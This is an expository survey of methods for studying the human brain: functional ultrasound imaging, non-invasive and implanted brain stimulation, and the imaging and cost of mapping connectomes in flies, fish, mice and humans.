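The skull absorbs ultrasound and bends it unevenly, because it varies in thickness and carries sound much faster than soft tissue does. Lower frequencies get through more easily, but at 0.5 MHz the image would be worse than with ordinary functional MRI. Surgeons have used functional ultrasound during brain operations, and doctors have used it through the soft spot in newborns' skulls. To image awake adults for longer, researchers turned to people with plastic skull implants, which transmit sound much better than bone.

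Rabut and colleagues worked with a 35-year-old man who had lost a 16 cm long piece of skull after a head injury. His surgeons fitted an acrylic implant that was only 2 mm thick over a 34 by 50 mm area, above regions that control movement and process touch. (In rats, 2 mm of acrylic halved the signal.) The man alternated between resting for 100 seconds and joining dots on a screen with a joystick for 50 seconds. A decoder told the two states apart with 84.7% accuracy. Always guessing "rest" might have scored about 67%, because rest took up two-thirds of the time, but the decoder recognised both states about equally well. Several areas also responded when he played the guitar during a scan, but the team couldn't tell whether these areas were responding to the movement, the touch or the music.

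The same man later took part in a more demanding experiment. Lin, Callier and colleagues (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging through a human cranial window for mesoscopic mapping*, asked him to move his wrist, a finger, his lips or his tongue, and in other sessions to move one finger at a time. They imaged a single plane 38 mm wide and 49 mm deep, with pixels 0.3 mm across, about every 1.65 seconds. In the best session of each kind, their decoders identified the body part from a single trial with over 95% accuracy and the finger with over 75%, compared with 25% and 20% for guessing. When the team applied the same decoders to data from two other days, accuracy fell to about 70% for body parts and 40 to 45% for fingers, possibly because the probe had shifted slightly.

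The decoder did better with signals from the area that senses the body (97%) than with signals from the area that controls movement (76%). It may therefore have relied partly on the sensation of moving. The images were about as fine as the sharpest MRI scans described earlier and took a third of the time, but each covered a single slice of brain instead of a slab.

In *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound* (2025), Soloukey, Verhoef and colleagues studied two men with ordinary plastic skull implants that surgeons had not thinned for imaging. Each wore a 3D-printed helmet that held the probe in place while he pouted, licked his lips or had them brushed by a researcher. In one man, the same patch of cortex responded again after 13 and 21 months, and it overlapped with the area that functional MRI had found. The team also imaged him as he walked, pushing the equipment on a cart.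 The other man completed only two sessions before his brain tumour returned and he died.

These studies show that ultrasound can locate a response and find it again nearly two years later. This helps with the first check if the working parts are patches of cortex rather than particular cells. Ultrasound is too slow for the second check, except for processes that unfold over several seconds. None of the studies involved perturbing the brain or comparing rival explanations, and the participants had injured brains. In monkeys, researchers have decoded where an animal intends to move before it moves, which is closer to a decision but is still decoding.

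The first larger study concerns emotion. Forest Neurotech, a non-profit, built an ultrasound device called Forest 1, and a hospital in London is testing it with £6.5 million from the British research agency ARIA. By July 2026 the hospital had recruited 18 of a planned 20 people with a missing or replaced piece of skull, and seven had finished, according to BHR Hospitals' *Brain injury survivors reflect on our groundbreaking trial*. In one task, participants judge whether a word is positive or negative while ignoring a happy or sad face beside it. In another, they watch short videos chosen to make them happy or sad. The hospital has not yet reported findings. If the results are clear, they will bear more directly on motives and judgement than any study of fingers or lips. However, each participant's injury determines which part of the brain the probe can image, so the team may struggle to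 compare the same area across people.

More people could take part if surgeons routinely chose sound-transparent materials when they repaired a skull. Better materials are under development. In *Microscale acoustic metamaterials as conformal sonotransparent skull prostheses* (2023), Kim, Rabut and colleagues tested a light, stiff skull replacement in mice and could still image through it after more than four months. But surgeons are unlikely to remove healthy bone for research, so studies of healthy volunteers depend on imaging through an intact skull.

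### Imaging through the intact skull

The best evidence that functional ultrasound can work through the adult skull comes from *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull* (Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues, 2026). The team strengthened the signal with coded pulses, steadied the head, and used software to correct for movement and filter out echoes from tissue. Thirteen healthy adults alternated between breathing normally and holding their breath, and the measured blood volume closely followed both their breathing and the oxygen level in their blood. However, holding one's breath changes blood flow throughout the brain, while a thought changes it much less and only in a small area. The team did not test whether their method could detect this smaller change.

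Aleph, an American company, has produced a sharper image, though of blood vessels rather than brain activity. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows the vessels of a living person in three dimensions, through the skull. The company injected tiny gas bubbles, which reflect sound far better than blood cells do. If the bubbles are sparse enough, software can locate the centre of each one much more precisely than the wavelength would normally allow. The positions recorded over four minutes form a detailed map of the vessels. Aleph wants to measure changes in blood flow without bubbles. It hopes that machine learning will recover the weaker signal from the raw echoes, but has not yet shown that this works.

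Two better-known companies have plans but no published human results. Bridge Neurotech announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026 and intends to build a wearable device. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that the company's first human study is recruiting healthy adults and people with plastic skull implants. Comparing the two groups on the same task would show how much of the signal the skull removes.

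Merge Labs has far more money ($252 million from OpenAI and others) and a more ambitious plan. Its founders include Mikhail Shapiro, who helped lead the Caltech studies of the man with the acrylic window, and two co-founders of Forest Neurotech. As of May, BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* listed the company's work as preclinical. Merge wants neurons to make proteins whose echo changes when the cell is active, so that ultrasound could detect neural activity directly rather than through blood flow. If this worked, it could remove the delay and ambiguity of the blood signal and reach much deeper than any microscope. But the proteins would require gene therapy, as calcium sensors do, and the first devices might still have to sit under the skull. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to "take many years".

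## Stimulating the brain to test causes

Even a perfect recording of the brain would not show what each neuron contributes. Suppose that neurons A and B both fire just before a person changes their mind. A may excite B, or a third neuron may excite both, and it is possible that none of them affects the decision. A longer recording would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Silencing A would help, because B should then fire less if A normally excites it. People who build models of the brain have the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters, and call for targeted perturbations to supply the missing evidence.

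The ideal way to test a theory that certain cells matter at a certain moment is to perturb only those cells at that moment. Researchers can come close to this in mice, but the methods available for people are much less precise.

### Switching cells with light

The standard method in animals is optogenetics. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off, as Kim and colleagues did in the fly's compass. The effect starts within milliseconds and usually ends soon after the light goes off.

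A simple beam affects every neuron in its path that carries the protein. To target individual cells, researchers use a hologram to split a laser into many small spots, each aimed at one neuron. In *Simultaneous two-photon imaging and two-photon optogenetics of cortical circuits in three dimensions*, Yang, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2018) stimulated more than 80 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice while filming the cells around them. When they activated selected interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, nearby cells responded less to what the mouse saw.

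Activating very few neurons can change what an animal perceives. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, researchers trained mice to report when a laser activated neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and activating more than about 37 did not improve their performance. As they learned, they could detect the activation of fewer neurons. However, the researchers chose the neurons arbitrarily and rewarded the mice for noticing their activation, so the experiment does not show what those neurons normally do.

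*Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* describes how researchers labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active while a rodent explored a place. They later reactivated those neurons while exposing the animal to something unpleasant, which created a fear memory. The labelled cells evidently carried enough of the memory of the place for the animal to learn from it.

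Optogenetics in people would require gene therapy and a way to get light into the brain, the same requirements that prevent calcium imaging. All the methods below work without altering genes, but none can target a single type of neuron.

### Magnetic pulses and weak currents

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a brief, strong current runs through a coil held against the head. This creates a changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces a current in the cortex that can make neurons fire. Each pulse lasts less than a millisecond, so a researcher can find out when an area contributes to answering a question by disturbing it 100 milliseconds after the question on one trial and 300 milliseconds after it on another.

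The pulse affects at least about a cubic centimetre of tissue, which contains tens of millions of neurons. The field weakens quickly with depth, so coils designed to reach deeper structures stimulate the cortex above those structures even more strongly. Each pulse makes a loud click and can twitch the scalp muscles, so people can often tell real stimulation from sham.

Transcranial electrical stimulation sends a current of one or two milliamps between pads on the scalp, often making the skin under them tingle. The current is too weak to make a resting neuron fire, but it can make neurons slightly more or less excitable, and an alternating current can shift the timing of their spikes. According to *Beyond the surface*, a 2025 review, much of the current flows through the scalp instead of the brain, and the rest spreads out and fades rapidly with depth. Researchers can't say which neurons the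 current affected, so they learn little about a mechanism from a change in behaviour.

### Current through implanted electrodes

Electrodes inside the brain can deliver current to a known place. Surgeons have long stimulated the brains of awake patients to find areas they should not remove, and researchers can use the same electrodes in experiments. The current acts within milliseconds and most strongly within a few millimetres of the contact. But axons are easier to excite than cell bodies, so the current also activates neurons elsewhere whose axons pass nearby. *Noninvasive Deep Brain Stimulation via Temporally Interfering Electric Fields* describes the result as a sparse, scattered set of active cells. Patients often feel nothing when the current is on, so leaving it off can be a convincing sham.

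Deep brain stimulation works the same way but uses permanent electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Doctors can switch it off, although some effects take hours to fade. *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a common target, altered patients' choices about whether to stay or leave. But switching the treatment on and off also changes patients' symptoms, which can affect their choices.

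Attempts to improve memory with implanted electrodes have had inconsistent results. The review *Neuroprosthetics* describes an experiment in which stimulating the entorhinal cortex helped seven patients remember places. Another team tried to replicate it and found that stimulation made memory worse, possibly because its electrodes were in slightly different positions.

The timing of stimulation may matter as much as its position. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients who studied lists of words and later tried to recall them. In 39 sessions, software monitored the patient's brain activity and stimulated the left temporal cortex whenever it detected a state that usually preceded forgetting. In 22 other sessions, the stimulation came at random moments. Compared with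 each patient's recall of lists studied without stimulation, recall improved by 12.4% on average with the well-timed stimulation and changed by less than 1% with the randomly timed stimulation.

Random timing is a stronger control than no current because it should reproduce any general effect of stimulation. The difference between good and random timing is less certain than the improvement with good timing. An earlier analysis, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, found a 10.4% gain with good timing and a 3.4% loss with random timing, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.08).

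Patients with poor memories improved the most, by about 21.5%, compared with 2.8% for the others. Some of them may have scored low on the unstimulated lists by chance, though patients in the random group showed no such pattern. Stimulation also helped more at sites with stronger connections to areas involved in learning words. These findings show that the effect of a current depends on the brain's state and wiring, but they don't show how neurons store a word.

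### Focused ultrasound

Ultrasound can reach deep structures without surgery. A device sends sound waves from many directions so that they arrive at the target in step and reinforce one another. Surgeons already use intense ultrasound to destroy small areas of tissue. At much lower intensities, the waves move the tissue very slightly and probably open force-sensitive ion channels in neurons' membranes. Researchers haven't yet established exactly how this changes firing. In awake rodents, Ramachandran, Gao and colleagues found that the effect depended on the cell type and the pulse pattern (*Parameter-dependent cell-type specific effects of transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation*, 2025), so it is hard to predict whether a given setting will excite a structure or suppress it.

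The skull weakens the waves and puts them out of step. Sound takes about 2 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cross 3 mm of soft tissue but only about 1 microsecond to cross the same thickness of bone. At 555,000 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 1.8 microseconds. If one wave passes through 3 mm more bone than another, it arrives about half a cycle early, and the two waves nearly cancel instead of adding up. To correct for this, the device must shift each source's wave by

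phase shift = 2π × frequency × change in travel time

Martin, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*, built a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources that they could control separately. They used a CT scan of each participant's skull to simulate how sound would travel through it and calculate the settings for each source. Water filled the gap between the helmet and the participant's shaved head, and a custom mask held the head still. Participants still lay about 1.5 mm from their planned position on average, so the team adjusted the settings before stimulation. In tests with real skull caps, the focus was within 0.9 mm of the planned location and its pressure was within 21% of the planned value.

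The focus was 1.3 mm wide and 3.4 mm long, with a volume of 3 cubic millimetres. Martin and colleagues calculate that this is about a thousandth of the volume affected by an ordinary small ultrasound device. In cortex, the focus would still contain roughly 94,000 neurons. Its boundary is where the intensity falls to half its peak, so weaker sound also reaches the surrounding tissue.

The team aimed ultrasound at the left lateral geniculate nucleus, an 80-cubic-millimetre structure that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Seven people watched a checkerboard pattern while functional MRI measured their brain activity. During half of the viewing periods they received a 0.3-second pulse every three seconds, and during the other half the system was on but gave no ultrasound. The pulses increased the response of the visual cortex on the same side of the brain, with no significant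 change on the other side. In three participants, the team also stimulated another part of the thalamus, 23 mm away on average, and found no such effect.

In a second experiment, four people received 20-millisecond pulses five times a second for 80 seconds. This time the response of the visual cortex decreased. The reduction was still present in scans up to about 40 minutes after stimulation but was no longer significant after more than two hours. Martin and colleagues had not predicted whether this pattern of pulses would increase or decrease activity. Their scans were too coarse to measure a change in such a small part of the nucleus, so they inferred from the change in the visual cortex that they had hit the target.

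### Sound and touch

Although ultrasound is too high-pitched to hear, switching it on and off can produce a sound that travels through the skull to the ear. *Auditory confounds can drive online effects of transcranial ultrasonic stimulation in humans* reports that this sound can produce effects that look like those of direct brain stimulation. It recommends stimulating a control region or using sham stimulation with a matching sound. A masking noise can also help, but may need adjusting for each person.

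People can also feel the ultrasound. In *Parameter optimisation for mitigating somatosensory confounds during transcranial ultrasonic stimulation*, Kop, de Jong and colleagues (2025) directed it through the temples of 25 volunteers, using settings chosen to make any sensation strong. All of the volunteers reported touch, heat and pain at some point. The sensations were weaker when the team spread the energy over more of the scalp, increased each pulse gradually, or used longer and less intense pulses. A helmet with many sources has an advantage here because each source sends only a little of the energy through the skin.

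Neither sound nor touch easily explains the results from the helmet. A noise or a prickle should not change the visual cortex's response on only one side, and stimulating the control site should have produced similar sensations. But only three people received the control stimulation in the first experiment, so it needed replication with more participants.

A larger experiment has since provided this. In *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain*, Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues (2026) stimulated the same nucleus in a double-blind study of 24 healthy adults. Stimulating the nucleus increased activity there and in the part of the visual cortex connected to the stimulated spot, compared with stimulating a control site. The team used MRI to measure how far the ultrasound moved the tissue. People whose tissue moved more showed larger effects, but the intensity predicted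 by simulations was not significantly related to either the movement or the effect.

That is a serious problem for studies that rely on simulations to set the dose. *Controlled noninvasive modulation of deep brain regions in humans* instead measured how much each person's head weakened the sound. In two patients with depression, the researchers had to increase the amplitude by average factors of about 4.2 and 5.3. Since intensity is proportional to the square of amplitude, they had to raise the intensity roughly 17 and 28 times. Without such a measurement, two people given the same nominal dose could receive very different actual doses.

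### An experiment on learning from reward

Ultrasound has also changed how people learn from reward and punishment, which is closer to AI researchers' questions about motives. Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, tested 29 healthy people in three sessions each. They stimulated the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex in one session and the anterior insula in another, and played a matching sound without ultrasound in the third. Both areas are deep in the folds of the cortex. After 80 seconds of ultrasound or the sound alone, participants learned by trial and error whether to press a button or wait for each of several symbols. Some symbols could win them points and others could lose them points.

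People usually learn too much from rewards that follow an action and too little from punishments that follow inaction. The team represented this with a model in which the learned value of a response, *Q*, changes after each outcome:

new *Q* = *Q* + *ε* (*ρr* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the outcome, *ρ* is how strongly the person responds to outcomes, and *ε* is the learning rate. The bias raises *ε* when an action earns a reward and lowers it when inaction leads to a punishment. Stimulating the insula reduced the bias by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with sham stimulation. Stimulating the cingulate had no significant effect on the bias, but it strengthened the habit of repeating a response because the symbol signaled a reward, even when the response had not earned one.

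General distraction does not easily explain these different effects. But the researchers had mainly expected stimulation to change the tendency to act when a reward is possible and hold back when punishment is possible, and it did not. They had thought effects on learning were plausible but had not predicted this exact pattern. The sham stimulation also reproduced the sound of real stimulation but not the feeling on the scalp. Replicating both effects after predicting them would provide much stronger evidence that the two areas have different functions.

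### Temporal interference

Temporal interference tries to reach deep structures with electricity. Two pairs of electrodes on the scalp send currents through the head at slightly different frequencies, for example 2,000 and 2,005 cycles a second. Where the currents overlap with equal strength, their sum is

cos(2π*f*₁*t*) + cos(2π*f*₂*t*) = 2 cos(π(*f*₁ − *f*₂)*t*) cos(π(*f*₁ + *f*₂)*t*)

The first factor on the right makes the combined current grow and shrink five times a second. The idea is that neurons respond to this slow rhythm but not to either fast current alone, so the effect is greatest where the currents overlap most strongly.

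*Non-invasive temporal interference electrical stimulation of the human hippocampus* (Violante, Alania and colleagues, 2023) tested the principle with a computer model and electrodes in a human cadaver. In the model, the slow rhythm had a strength of 0.26 volts per metre in the hippocampus and 0.10 to 0.18 in the cortex above it. The researchers then scanned 20 people who were learning to match names to faces, and found that the stimulation altered hippocampal activity but not how many names the participants recalled. In a separate experiment, the stimulation did improve memory accuracy.

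Temporal interference stimulation seems to have a weak physical effect. Vieira, Krause and Pack (2024), in *Temporal interference stimulation disrupts spike timing in the primate brain*, recorded single neurons in monkeys and found that the stimulation changed when neurons fired but not how often. They estimate that it is 80% weaker than other non-invasive forms. Semenov, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Excitation and polarization of isolated neurons by high-frequency sine waves*, found that isolated neurons respond to the fast currents alone, so the method may also stimulate tissue near the electrodes. Aziziaram, Fromm and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference stimulation*, describe the findings on human behaviour as inconsistent.

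The table compares the methods used in people. The sizes and times are approximate because they depend on the equipment and settings.

| Method | Tissue affected | Depth | Timing | After it stops | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stimulation | 1 cubic cm or more | Mainly outer cortex | Milliseconds | Brief; up to an hour after repeated pulses | Click and muscle twitch |
| Weak scalp current | Several cm across | Mainly outer cortex | Usually minutes | Minutes to an hour | Tingling skin |
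| Temporary implanted electrode | A few mm, plus distant cells | Wherever doctors place it | Milliseconds | Usually brief; can trigger a seizure | Activation of passing axons |
| Deep brain stimulation | A few mm, plus distant cells | Deep structures | Usually continuous | Fades over minutes to hours | Changes in symptoms |
| Focused ultrasound | 3 cubic mm to several cubic cm | Deep structures and cortex | Tens of milliseconds or longer | Sometimes 40 minutes or more | Sound and touch |
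| Temporal interference | Centimetres | Deep structures | Follows a slow rhythm | Uncertain | Effects near the scalp electrodes |

### Stimulating while recording single neurons

A change in behaviour is easier to interpret when researchers can see what the stimulation did to the neurons. Electrical stimulation makes this difficult because a pulse at the electrode may reach a volt, thousands of times the voltage of a spike recorded outside a cell. The pulse can overload the recording equipment and hide real spikes, so neurons may appear to stop firing when they have not.

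Campbell, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation*, combined the two methods in 23 epilepsy patients. The patients looked at pictures, and the team stimulated the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and memory, for one second after half of them. Microwires recorded neurons there and in three connected areas. Of the 156 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 30% changed their firing rate on stimulated trials, some firing more and others less, compared with 15% on trials without stimulation. The team checked that undetected spikes could not explain all of the apparent suppression.

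About a day later, patients recognised 75.0% of the pictures followed by stimulation and 75.7% of the others. Memory was noticeably better with stimulation in 37% of sessions and worse in 20%, but the share of neurons affected did not predict a change in either direction. The experiment shows that a current can alter single neurons in several areas without consistently affecting memory.

Stimulation during sleep has had a clearer effect. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* (Geva-Sagiv, Mankin and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that the brain strengthens memories when slow waves and faster rhythms coincide across brain areas. Patients learned pairs of pictures before sleep. Software then tracked slow waves near the hippocampus and delivered brief bursts of current elsewhere in the cortex at a chosen point in the wave.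 All six patients who received these bursts in the prefrontal cortex recognised pictures more accurately the next morning than after a night without stimulation, but none of the three who received bursts without regard to the wave's timing did.

The well-timed bursts also made neurons fire more closely in step with the slow waves, as the theory predicted. The study combined a perturbation, a control and recordings of single neurons, but the groups were very small, and the patients did not become reliably better at remembering which pictures belonged together.

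Researchers can also use stimulation to try to imitate the neurons' own activity. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) recorded hippocampal neurons in 14 patients as they looked at images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. The team used these recordings to calculate a separate four-second pattern of pulses for each category and patient, then played it back through the same electrodes when the patient saw new images. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of patient-category combinations, with nearly two improvements for every decline. The team acknowledges that the patterns were not very accurate. It also tried random pulses on only a few trials in five patients, so the study is weak evidence that the content of the pattern mattered.

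No experiment described here has done the same for reasoning, but researchers could build on the hidden-rule task of Courellis and colleagues, in which a change of rule shifted hippocampal activity in a similar direction for different pictures. They would record a patient's neurons one day to find the direction of the shift, then look for a pattern of pulses that pushes activity the same way. If the shift causes the inference, patients should start answering as if the rule had changed for all the pictures. A control pattern with the same total current should not have this effect. The recordings would have to confirm that each pattern changed the neurons' activity as intended.

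If the right pattern raised the share of such answers from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need about 200 trials with each pattern for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for 15 minutes in an operating theatre, but a patient who spends days in hospital could complete them. The number of neurons is a harder limit because this experiment would have to find the shift in one person, whereas Courellis and colleagues pooled cells from many patients.

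Stimulating with ultrasound could avoid the electrical interference that a stimulating electrode causes. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound remotely modulates extrastriate visual cortex*, Yu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) directed ultrasound at a monkey's frontal cortex and recorded its effects on spiking in a distant visual area. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a study of six epilepsy patients in which ultrasound changed the field potentials recorded at its target. Adding microwires to such a study would show whether individual human neurons respond as they do in animals.

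### What could pass the perturbation check in time

To meet the three-year window, a project would have to use equipment that already works. Focused ultrasound is the best candidate for testing theories about small structures, because researchers can use it in healthy people, choose the target and repeat the session. Martin and colleagues say that their helmet can also reach the hypothalamus. Researchers could then test a theory of how innate rewards in the hypothalamus guide learning by checking whether stimulation changes the choices that the theory predicts. But they would first have to establish whether the pulses excite or suppress the hypothalamus, since the answer for the visual system may not apply there.

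Researchers can use magnetic stimulation to test when an area of the outer cortex contributes to a decision. The technique has been available for decades, so better theories are more likely than better coils to produce new explanations. Temporal interference and weak scalp currents are much less promising until researchers can show that they reliably affect the intended neurons.

Implanted electrodes are the only realistic way to test theories about patterns of activity across single neurons in people. In 2027, hospitals could use existing equipment to begin an experiment like the one on hidden rules, but they would need to find suitable patients, and a negative result might mean only that the electrodes missed the important cells. If a theory depends on one type of cell, researchers will still have to test it with optogenetics in animals and use the human experiments to check its broader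 predictions.

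## Mapping the brain's wiring after death

To decide which cells to stimulate, researchers need to know which neurons connect to which. In mammals, they can map these connections fully only in dead tissue. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them.

### From tissue to a map

Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure. In animals, they usually pump these through the blood vessels as the animal dies. They then stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which collects in cell membranes and makes the edge of each cell visible under an electron microscope.

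Jain and Lichtman describe two ways to image a block of stained tissue. A technician can slice the whole block, collect the slices on tape and photograph each one. Or the microscope can photograph the top of the block, remove a thin layer and photograph the surface underneath. A diamond knife cuts slices 25 to 100 nanometres thick. A beam of ions can remove layers of only 5 to 20 nanometres, but more slowly. Researchers generally want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide.

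Software aligns the images and groups the voxels that belong to the same cell, a step called segmentation. It also marks the synapses. Proofreaders then look for two kinds of error. In a split, the software has cut one neuron into pieces, so the map loses every connection beyond the cut. In a merge, it has joined two neurons and given each the other's connections. Finally, researchers annotate the map with cell types and, where they can infer them, the neurotransmitters the cells release.

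Long axons make rare errors serious. An axon that runs one millimetre crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software has a probability *p* of losing the axon at each slice, its chance of following the axon through *n* slices is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With one error in every 50,000 slices on average, that chance is only 37%. To raise it to 90%, the software would have to make about a tenth as many errors. Many axons in a mouse's brain are much longer than a millimetre, and damaged or missing slices add further breaks.

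### Electrons, swollen tissue and X-rays

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues put the microscopes' long-run speed at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, after allowing for maintenance and changes of sample. A mouse's brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels 10 nanometres wide. At the higher speed, one machine would take about 80 years to image it, and twenty would take four. Each machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The images show structure in great detail but almost nothing about which receptors or ion channels a cell has.

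Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. The microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue swells to 16 times its original width, that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. Antibodies can then attach coloured labels to chosen proteins in the same sample.

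A version called LICONN, with human proofreading, has traced neurons in the mouse's cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as electron microscopy. It can show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. It can also label a protein found in gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells, which electron microscopes often miss. But it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse's brain. The demonstration used a fairly cheap, standard microscope, and faster ones should shorten that time considerably.

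E11 Bio, an American non-profit, has developed a way to recognise the same neuron in different places. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes injecting a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Each neuron picks up a random combination of tags, which acts as a barcode. If a slice is missing, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap. After expanding the tissue fivefold, the team imaged a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of hippocampus and detected about 9 million synapses. With barcodes, software traced labelled neurons about eight times further before making an error than it did in similar light microscopy images without them. This figure does not compare the method with electron microscopy.

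Eighteen tags allow 262,143 combinations, but some are much more common than others. Each tag appeared in about 20% of cells. If the tags were independent, the chance that two random neurons had the same barcode would be

(0.2² + 0.8²)¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. In the small sample, 80% of cells still had a unique barcode, but in a whole mouse's brain each neuron would match tens of thousands of others. Software can reduce the confusion by comparing only pieces that lie near each other. Adding tags would help more. With 40 tags at the same frequency, a neuron would match about 14 others in the entire brain. Getting the viruses into nearly every neuron may be harder, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the better injections into the bloodstream as reaching 5 to 20% of brain cells.

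X-rays pass through thick tissue, so technicians need to cut far fewer slices. X-ray imaging has revealed individual synapses in small samples, but it usually requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists also want to use. A group of Asian and Australian synchrotrons called SYNAPSE has imaged one cubic millimetre a minute at a resolution of 300 nanometres. A voxel of that size has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel. Images this coarse can show where cells lie and where some long fibres run, but not which neurons form synapses with each other.

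| Method | Finest detail | Time for a mouse's brain with one instrument | Molecular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | About 10 nanometres | 80 years | Very little |
| LICONN | 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth | 370 years in its first form | Several proteins, including synapse markers |
| PRISM | 35 nanometres across, 80 in depth | No published estimate | 18 barcode tags and 5 synapse proteins |
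| Fast X-ray imaging | 300 nanometres | About 8 hours, without synapses | Very little |

### What researchers have mapped

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took more than a decade of tracing by hand and appeared in 1986. The first connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, from a female, followed in 2024. That brain contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026). Hundreds of scientists, along with volunteers and paid proofreaders, corrected the software's tracing.

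In September 2026, a team that included the Janelia Research Campus, Google and Britain's MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced the connectome of a male fly. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it covers 166,700 neurons across the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can therefore follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare the male's brain with the female's to look for the wiring behind differences in behaviour, such as courtship.

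Several teams had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish by late 2025. Software had segmented the images, and proofreaders were still correcting the results. Scientists can film most of a larva's neurons before mapping the same brain, which they can't do in any mammal.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain | 139,255 | More than 50 million | Complete |
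| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Many millions | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish brain | About 100,000 | Not yet settled | Under way in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic mm | About 100,000 | More than half a billion | About 2% of neurons by 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 cubic mm | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 104 cells at first release |

The mouse sample came from the MICrONS project, which also recorded neural activity in that piece of cortex while the mouse was alive. Researchers can therefore check whether neurons that respond to similar images tend to connect to each other. But most of the cells extend beyond the sample, so the map shows only parts of them. Proofreading about 1,500 of the neurons took years and more than a million corrections.

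The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It was a slab 0.17 mm thick with a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres, and its images filled 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). If a human brain has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the slab's share was

1.05 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00009%

or slightly less than a millionth. By number of neurons it was smaller still, about one in five million. Expert proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, so all 16,000 would take one person about 28 years. Even so, the sample contained surprises, including pairs of neurons with unusually strong connections and axons tied in knots. Nobody has shown what the knots do, if anything.

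### The price of a mouse's brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, so its connectome would cost $7 billion at the zebrafish price. In their proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Marblestone and Payne predict that a mouse connectome could soon cost about $30 million, or 43 cents per neuron, which is less than 1/200 of the zebrafish price.

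The zebrafish price probably understates the starting cost for a mouse. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so there is roughly 20 times as much tissue to trace for each neuron. Proofreading a large neuron in the mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour, even without following the axon to distant parts of the brain. If every neuron cost that much, proofreading alone would cost $28 billion, although many neurons are simpler.

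*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks the cost down by step, using estimates from Wellcome, a British research charity. The table applies the savings Payne expects to those estimates.

| Step | With electron microscopy | Expected saving | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8 million to $80 million |
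| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | Nearly all | Close to zero |

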